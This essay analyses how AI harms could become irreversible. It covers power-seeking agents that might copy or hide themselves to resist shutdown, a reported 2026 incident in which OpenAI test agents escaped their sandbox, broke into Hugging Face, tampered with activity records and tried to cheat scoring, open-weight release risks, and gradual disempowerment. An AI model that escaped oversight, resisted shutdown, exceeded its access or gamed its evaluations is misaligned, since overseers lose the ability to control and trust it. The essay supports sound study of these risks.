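An AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts on its own to carry out a task, might resist being stopped, because it can't finish the task once someone has switched it off. It could copy itself to other computers, hide the copies, or interfere with the people removing them. The time left to stop it would then depend partly on what it did. Melting ice may go on shrinking for centuries even if people cool the air, but it doesn't act to counter their efforts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. They made no attempt to survive being switched off, and OpenAI stopped them, but only after missing warning signs for weeks.

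### Passive and adversarial irreversibility

Irreversibility can be passive, as with Greenland's ice, or adversarial, when an agent acts to prevent people from undoing the change. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) illustrates the difference with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up and spreads easily, but it isn't trying to spread and can't outwit the people trying to contain it.

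Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans based on a model of the world. That model is good enough for them to work out what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning them off. Such a system need not value power or survival for its own sake. It would have a reason to gain and keep power because more resources help with almost any goal and being switched off hinders almost any goal.

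This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't show that every capable system will act on them. Carlsmith accepts that a lot of useful work may not require systems of this kind. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from them by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and he later raised it to more than 10 per cent. AI that does not seek power could still do great harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist being stopped. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem in time.

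Dean Ball gives a more concrete version in "On the loose" (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. An agent with a long task may find it rational to hold on to its computing power, money, credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would interfere with the task. It doesn't have to be conscious to do this. Ball distinguishes "rogue" agents, which do things nobody approved, from "self-sovereign" agents, the self-supporting kind described earlier, which nobody could stop by unplugging machines in one place. The agents in the July break-in were rogue but not self-sovereign. A self-sovereign agent might support itself lawfully and cause no trouble.

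Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, partly because some well-funded people have said they intend to release them. That may be right, but there would be few of them if working alone did not pay well, which Ball admits is possible.

An agent can also be hard to stop without resisting. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that hold their own digital money and run on networks of computers with many owners. On some of these networks, even the person who launched an agent cannot shut it down. The networks' designers wanted to prevent any single party from interfering, and this protects the agent whether or not it has any reason to survive. This irreversibility is still passive, but it would become adversarial if an agent moved to such a network to avoid a shutdown.

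### What an agent would need to survive alone

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. An ordinary agent runs on its owner's accounts and stops when the owner closes them. At the second level, an agent earns enough to pay its own costs, but the company that hosts it can still shut it down. At the third level, an agent copies itself to several hosts, so no single company can shut it down. At the highest level, it also changes its methods when companies find ways to block it.

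Money may be the hardest part for an agent trying to support itself. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or about $168 a week. If both figures applied to the same agent, it would have about $32 left for everything else, including failed attempts and copies of itself. One good week is also weak evidence of a steady income. Most tests of what agents can earn use a single isolated task, but an agent supporting itself would have to keep finding work as prices and rules changed.

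Qu and colleagues list other technical barriers. Online platforms check identities and ban automated accounts. Strangers can trick an agent into handing over its money or secrets. An agent that rewrites its own methods may make them worse, for example by adapting too closely to a short-lived opportunity.

Qu and colleagues don't think that these barriers, or control by governments and cloud companies, will prevent such agents altogether. They think central control "affects prevalence, not existence", and that even a few agents could do a lot of damage, as early malware did. But prevalence matters because people can remove a few copies more easily than many. Qu and colleagues' own condition for persistence is that new copies appear faster than people can take them down.

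### A race between copying and removal

Suppose that a program starts with 10 copies and doubles every 10 days, and that defenders can remove 100 copies a day once they begin. These numbers are invented, but they show how such a race can have a deadline. With N copies, the program adds about 0.069 × N a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the doubling time). Removal falls behind when this exceeds 100:

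N = 100 / 0.0693 ≈ 1,440

If nobody notices the program, it reaches that number in about 72 days.

| Illustration with invented numbers | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at which removal falls behind | About 1,440 | About 720 |
| Time to get there from 10 copies | About 72 days | About 31 days |
| Extra time if defenders can remove 200 a day | 10 days | 5 days |

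A two-day delay can decide whether defenders ever remove all the copies. In the slower case, defenders who start on day 60 face 640 copies and remove them all in a little over a week. If they start on day 71, removal takes about six weeks. If they start on day 73, they never finish unless they work faster. Doubling their capacity at the outset would have extended the deadline only by the time the copies take to double in number.

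So far the program only spreads, like an ordinary computer virus, so the irreversibility is passive. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to the AI case than nuclear waste is, but also lack the relevant kind of intelligence.

Unlike an ice sheet, a program can pass the point of no return by hindering efforts to stop it, even if its number of copies hasn't grown. At 1,000 copies, it adds about 69 a day, so defenders who remove 100 a day reduce the total by about 31 a day. If the program halves their removal rate, the threshold falls from 1,440 copies to 720, and the total rises by about 19 a day.

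If the program hides some of its copies, defenders may remove every copy they can see and declare the problem solved while ten remain. From those ten, the program could be back at 1,440 copies 72 days later. In the climate cases, people may fail to notice a commitment because the signs are weak or the records are short, but here the program might also be suppressing the signs.

The illustration leaves out two things that would help the defenders. The first is the running cost, which Ball considers the only limit on copying that is built into the technology. At a dollar an hour each, 1,440 copies would cost about $35,000 a day, so the program would have to earn or steal a lot of money to keep doubling. The second is that defenders can sometimes remove many copies at once. If most of the copies rented computers from the same company, that company could shut them all down together. This would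 help much less against an agent that had spread itself over many companies and countries.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

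Published accounts give different starting dates because they count from different events. Fortune (2026) traces the incident back to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and says the agents reached Hugging Face on 9 July. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers actions from 9 to 13 July but says the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days. The agents therefore probably began looking for a way in around 9 July and broke in on 11 July. The table combines these accounts with the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

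| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first unauthorized note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gains access to the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on duty let the test continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repairs the affected system, which also erases the message board; agents soon build another |
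| 9 July | Agents enter an outside application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

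Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI tools that look for unusual activity. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data, so it switched to a model it could run itself. AI can shorten the time people have left to act, but it can also shorten their reaction time if they have a suitable model ready.

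OpenAI was slower. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the managers who handled the July repairs did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had a system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. With at least 24 hours of warning, the urgency ratio would have been at most 0.5/24, about 0.02. The difficulty was noticing the danger and taking it seriously, as it was for the committee in *AI 2027*.

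The attack ended in stages. Many agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped around the start of 12 July when their test runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended together. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day, but some agents carried on inside OpenAI's own systems until the company began stopping the tests on 19 July. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the model that had done most of the damage.

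Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI set up a new process for reporting incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The first incidents it published under that process were these six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

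By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but had taken months to discover and disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

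Such delays would matter a great deal if agents were copying themselves. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first unauthorized note and the alert that led the company to stop the tests. A program that started with 10 copies on 12 May and doubled every 10 days would have had about 1,100 copies by the time of the alert, and the defenders in the illustration could still have removed them. If the copies had doubled every 5 days, the defenders' deadline would have passed in mid-June.

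### Whether any of it was irreversible

Most of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models. The main exception is some private test data that agents copied into a public dataset, because OpenAI can't undo its disclosure to anyone who saw it. This is a small-scale example of the passive irreversibility that also applies to published model weights.

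The message board is a harder case. OpenAI erased it, but agents had built another by 8 July. Nothing suggests that they were defending the board against OpenAI. They were stuck on their tasks and looking for help, but the clean-up failed much as it would have if they had been resisting. Another model later found and used access that earlier agents had left behind in OpenAI's systems, again without any apparent plan to survive. Cleaning up after agents involves some of the same difficulties whatever the agents' reasons are.

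Those reasons are fairly well documented. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The attack gained them nothing, because they already had answers that would have passed. They had wrongly assumed that the scoring system would also check how they obtained those answers.

Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is probably true, but many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A few refused or tried to stop the transfer of private data.

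The incident partly supports the argument about incentives. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group, as an agent with almost any goal might. Some also altered parts of their own activity records, though METR found only small tests of this, meant to fool the automated scoring system rather than people. But some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which is hard to describe as self-preservation. METR's investigators, who included Ajeya Cotra, spent only six days at OpenAI and did not examine what happened after 13 July, so their findings may be incomplete.

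Sceptics can fairly reply that people stayed in control throughout. Ball concedes that the agents never copied their weights or looked for other computers to run on, and that somebody could have physically unplugged OpenAI's machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but its remedies are ordinary ones, such as isolating risky programs and limiting what each credential can do. OpenAI also found that the tendency to compromise its infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold when a model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

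This is a good reason to doubt that the July agents were close to escaping for good. It is less reassuring about later agents, because it relies on OpenAI controlling the hardware, and an agent that copied itself elsewhere would no longer depend on that hardware. Even in July, being able to unplug the machines was of little use until someone saw a reason to do it.

### What people lost control of

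Whether OpenAI "lost control" depends on what the phrase means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They would lose it, for example, if a faulty program disrupted the food supply so badly that they could no longer reliably feed themselves.

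Chin and colleagues argue that control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system they rely on must also have goals that fit well enough with their own.

OpenAI wanted to test its models safely, but the agents were trying to pass by any available means. The alert on 27 June shows that OpenAI could observe at least part of the problem, but the cycle failed at the decision to let the test continue. In the copying illustration, by contrast, the defenders can see the copies and decide to remove them after day 72, but they no longer have the capacity to keep up.

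Control also comes in degrees, and one party can lose it while others keep it. OpenAI lost control of its tests but kept the ability to end them. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers for about two and a half days before regaining it. Most other people lost nothing. The incident was therefore a loss of control, but it would be misleading to suggest that humanity lost control of AI.

The definition is so broad that the term alone doesn't show how serious an event is. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control, as they define them, have long been possible. Identifying a point of no return also requires knowing whether people could regain control, and by when.

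In Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a less visible transition that comes well before people lose control. It happens when the time left before that loss becomes shorter than the time people need to learn how to keep control, which is when the urgency ratio U passes 1. Most of the people Russell talks to think this transition has already happened.

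That is an informal survey of the people one researcher knows, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either length of time. Russell's transition is also reversible in principle, since a slowdown like the one Amodei proposes could bring the ratio back below 1. According to Russell, one company's chief executive expects governments to step in only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and regards that as the best case. Waiting for such a disaster would use up some of the remaining time and would help only if people could still stop the AI systems afterwards.

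## Open release of model weights

When a company publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers the model learned in training), anyone can download the model, run it and alter it, and the company can't take it back. The date of a release is known, usually along with the time of day, whereas nobody knows to within a decade when the glaciers of West Antarctica became committed to retreat. If a release causes harm, most of the harm may come months or years later, which would give people time to protect themselves.

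### What a release makes permanent

Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and people use the model over the internet. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, this lets the developer watch for misuse, repair safeguards when users find a way around them, ban people, and withdraw the model altogether. OpenAI withdrew a model after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up all of these options, because other people's copies run on private machines it can't see.

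Once a model has been downloaded, deleting the original files achieves little. If 10,000 people download it and 99.9 per cent of them delete it when the developer asks, ten copies remain, and their owners can make any number of identical copies. The developer can no longer recall the model once one person who won't delete it has downloaded it.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so some safeguards are part of the weights. Someone who has the weights can often reverse this training, but may not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

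This irreversibility is passive, because a file of weights does nothing to avoid deletion, unlike an agent that spreads copies of itself. The people who misuse the model may resist by hiding their copies or working from countries where the police leave them alone. They are ordinary criminals and spies, who can do serious harm, but governments have long experience dealing with both.

Releasing a model's weights makes the model permanently available, but it doesn't make any particular harm inevitable. Even when it is too late to keep the model from criminals, there may still be time to repair the software they would attack.

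### Why the harm may come later

A skilled attacker with the right tools could misuse a new model on the day of its release. Most attackers need longer, and the model may become more dangerous over time even though the released file never changes. Users train it further and connect it to better tools, such as programs that let a model plan a break-in, try one method after another and learn from each failure. Improving such a program can make an old model better at hacking.

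A release might also cause harm only later, once running the model costs less. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and estimates a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Suppose an attack on a small business costs $1,000 in computing and brings in $100 on average, so nobody bothers. If the cost halves every six months, it drops below $100 after about 20 months, and attacks on small businesses might then multiply quite suddenly. These numbers are invented, but they show how a release could look harmless for more than a year before the harm appears, even if nobody releases anything new.

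### The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and British and American government testers examined it while the weights were still private. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to exploit them, but it never turned one into full control of what the target computer runs, whereas the best closed models succeeded on about 20.

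Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

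Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the published version 81 per cent, and the old Kimi K3 33.3 per cent.

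Cutting the obvious hacking material from the training data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. An attacker who fails can usually try again. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out, so the effect may shrink with time. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers have shown the drawbacks or benefits of their precautions. The comparison also shows that a model that is very good at programming can still be fairly good at hacking without that material.

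Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are on Hugging Face. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so the weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte. Even the compressed version is far too large to run on a home computer, but a criminal group that can rent or steal time on a large computer could run it.

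In the twelve days between the announcement and the release of the weights, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own services, and the company could still have changed its mind. Outsiders had little time to persuade it to. The British and American testers had published their results on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) came out on 8 December, 34 days after the new model's weights. It found that the model was about as good as a leading closed model from June at attacking three simulated networks with stronger defences, and was the first open model to reach this level. Network defenders can use this finding, but it came too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

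### The rise in attacks

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The NCSC attributes the rise to attackers combining automated hacking programs, which security professionals built to test their own defences, with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to models from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

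There is no evidence connecting the rise to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The NCSC named no model, and the rise began about two months before the model's weights were available. Attackers could choose from several other open models, and some may have used the resellers instead.

The NCSC's account fits the idea that harm can lag behind a release. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Open models in the summer were still well behind the best closed ones at hacking, so the attackers probably needed cheap models that were good enough and programs like Artex to run them in, rather than a breakthrough.

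The rise in attacks also took time to recognize. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued repairs at record rates, but on 22 September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one by 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise to September. These statements aren't quite comparable, because the earlier ones measured attacks against the surge in newly discovered flaws. Still, attacks had probably been increasing for weeks before officials could say so.

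### The case for openness

Open models have large benefits, and some come from the same permanence that makes a release risky. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone, and no company can change the hospital's copy, raise its price or discontinue it. Researchers can examine the model's internals, which some kinds of safety research require. Moonshot argues that open models also help people find flaws in old software that nobody has checked for years. Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself to analyse the July attack.

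Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that critics should therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Under their test, an assessor first identifies a specific threat, such as criminals breaking into company networks, then asks how large it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties in the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps, and that the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk in many areas.

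The US government took a similar view. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the moment, but collect evidence and be ready to act if the evidence changed. That was a reasonable position about the models of 2024. The evidence has clearly changed since then. Two years later, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of its ten attempts, although the simulated network was small and undefended.

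Moonshot defends publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro by arguing that the marginal risk is small. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it doesn't want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company adds that closed models with greater hacking ability had been on the market for at least three months. Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave little extra help to an attacker who mainly needed to turn known flaws into working attacks.

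This defence has two weaknesses. First, a closed model with monitoring and safeguards is a poor baseline for an open model without them, because an attacker can't use the closed model freely. Second, a model that adds little on one test may add more on another. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level that no open model had reached before on AISI's simulated network tests, which require a model to carry out a long attack from start to finish.

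Marginal risk can also add up across releases. For example, if five companies in turn each publish a model that scores ten points higher than the last on a hacking test, the score could rise from 30 to 80, although each company can truthfully say that it added only ten points. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge a single release, but a government that considers only marginal risk could approve every release and still be unhappy with the total increase.

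### The gap as time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that governments can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that once the leading companies build a model with a new ability, the cost for others to match it keeps falling. But there is usually a delay before the ability is available to everyone, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should concentrate on using this time to strengthen society's defences.

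For hacking, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, ranging from data analyst to expert level, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated network attacks, which depend more on long planning, the gap was nearly seven months, though AISI considers this comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. The gap was roughly the same by December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after the closed model it matched. The gap for AI in general seems similar, at four to eight months according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

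Whether that is long enough depends on how long the defender's work takes. Suppose a hospital needs two months to install repairs on all its computers. With a buffer of four to seven months, its urgency ratio is between about 0.3 (2/7) and 0.5 (2/4), so it can finish in time. If it also needs 18 months to replace old equipment that no longer receives repairs, the ratio for that job is between about 2.6 and 4.5, so it cannot finish the replacement in time.

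Defenders don't always get the full buffer. The closed models that made the largest jump in hacking ability appeared in April 2026, but the Five Eyes warning came in June, when up to half of a four-month buffer had already passed. Software makers have since used the time well, and the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and the NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. Many organizations evidently could have protected themselves but didn't, and a longer buffer might not have helped them much.

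### The value of waiting

A developer can lengthen the buffer by waiting before it publishes the weights. Economists have a general argument for delaying irreversible steps. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Since the wilderness can't be restored after building, only waiting keeps both options open. If people expect to learn more, losing the chance to act on that knowledge counts against building now, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

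The same reasoning applies to releasing model weights. Suppose that a release brings benefits worth 10, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and causes harm worth 60. Releasing it now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 on average, so it seems worthwhile. Now suppose that waiting a few months reduces the benefits to 8 but reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer then releases the model only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average.

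| Choice | Result if the model is safe (90%) | Result if it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the answer, release only if safe | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 8 | −52 | 2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, but defenders halve the harm | 8 | −22 | 5 |

If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting is worth only 2, less than the 4 from releasing now. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if someone uses it to test the model. If the tests catch a dangerous model with probability p and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 2 + 5.2p, which exceeds 4 once p is above about 0.38. With these numbers, tests that miss more than half of all dangerous models could still justify the wait.

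The last row of the table combines this argument with Toner's. A delay can be worthwhile if people use it to repair their software, even if nobody learns anything about the model.

The advantage of waiting depends heavily on the release being irreversible. Suppose the developer keeps the model closed and can withdraw it after a tenth of the harm has occurred. Offering it immediately is then worth at least 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, more than any of the choices in the table. This is a good reason to offer a model as a closed service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it published the weights after twelve days, which is not long for outsiders to find out whether a model is dangerous. Waiting also delays some benefits of openness, such as private use in a hospital, and testers may never discover a danger that appears only when millions of people have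 adapted the model in their own ways.

Waiting also achieves less if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, because the cautious developer gives up some of the benefits and the harm happens anyway. DeepSeek's model had already put Moonshot in roughly this position, at least on Moonshot's own test. A delay achieves much more when every developer near the frontier observes it, but competing companies are unlikely to manage that unless governments agree on the limits in advance.

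## Gradual loss of human control

People could lose control of their future without any AI system escaping or attacking them. Companies, governments and ordinary users might each hand over a little more work and judgement to AI because it helps them at the time, until human decisions hardly matter. Of the AI cases, this is the most like the loss of an ice sheet, because it could take decades and people might be committed to it long before they noticed, as they may be to the loss of glaciers in West Antarctica. But a shrinking ice sheet doesn't make governments worse at cutting emissions, whereas people who rely more and more on AI would be losing their ability to respond. A long lag may therefore leave much less opportunity to act than its length suggests.

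### Too late to object

Kokotajlo's post on the date of AI takeover gives two slower examples besides the superhuman system confined to its developer's computers. In one, many fairly weak AI systems are already part of the economy and beginning to speed up its growth. Their abilities improve much faster than knowledge of how to make them safe. They also earn so much money that attempts to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power meet too much political opposition. People wish they had built a political movement years earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

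In the other example, AI isn't very capable except at persuasion. The factions with the most money and data use it so well that public debate becomes hopelessly tribal, and nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risks seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the people who worry about AI might fall out with one another or get worse at judging what is true.

In both examples, the point of no return comes when people can no longer agree to act, possibly while the AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. But political opposition to acting can collapse, for instance after a serious accident, so people might think they had passed this point when they hadn't.

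### Damage that builds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems trivial by itself.

The process begins when separate AI systems cause local problems, which spread to whatever depends on those systems. The problems then make one another worse. A government that expands AI surveillance, for example, may provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance, and weaken its democratic institutions each time. As the damage grows, society becomes less able to correct its problems, so each new one is more likely to add to the damage than to prompt a repair.

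Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Countries are too divided and distrustful to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

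If this is right, society is committed to collapse once it has become too fragile to survive a shock that will probably come eventually. The lag between commitment and collapse then depends partly on luck. If a large enough shock has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of one within ten years is about 40 per cent. The collapse that follows is quick, so people who had watched the decline for decades might have only days to deal with the result.

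The comparison with greenhouse gases slightly overstates the similarity. Carbon dioxide emissions all add to one quantity, which scientists can measure and compare with a threshold, but nobody knows how to combine AI harms as different as fake videos and lost jobs into one total. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds to later research and suggests that separate bodies monitor each sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks building up across the banking system.

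Past civilizations have also collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. Those connections could spread a collapse everywhere, but they don't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. The argument for severe damage therefore seems stronger than the one for permanent damage.

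### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a sudden shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't run without human work. If AI does that work instead, institutions lose their main reason to look after people, and votes and strikes become much less effective.

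In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want, and people can afford it because they work. But a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make faster decisions. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so fewer people have those skills and companies need AI more. As people's share of income falls, companies have less reason to make things for them.

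Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, where they can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing might also listen to its citizens less, even if it still held elections. Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect (Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is), so strong institutions may offer some protection.

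Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without living followers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which brings looser rules and more profit. Even a sensible remedy can backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now rely for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

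People as a whole could gradually lose their influence even if no AI system had hostile aims and every system did exactly what its owner asked. Solving the technical problem of alignment would therefore not be enough to prevent this loss.

Kulveit and colleagues don't say how long this would take, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw about a 40 per cent chance that people would cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to extinction. Critch expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. That suggests a lag of about ten years between ceding control and extinction, far shorter than an ice sheet's, though it is only one researcher's guess.

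### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are much less worried. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI affects the world when people use it, not when a company develops it. First someone has to turn a model into a useful product. Then people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to change. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

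Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes this in AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But he doesn't expect adoption to be instant. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 per cent chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50 per cent chance that less than ten years will.

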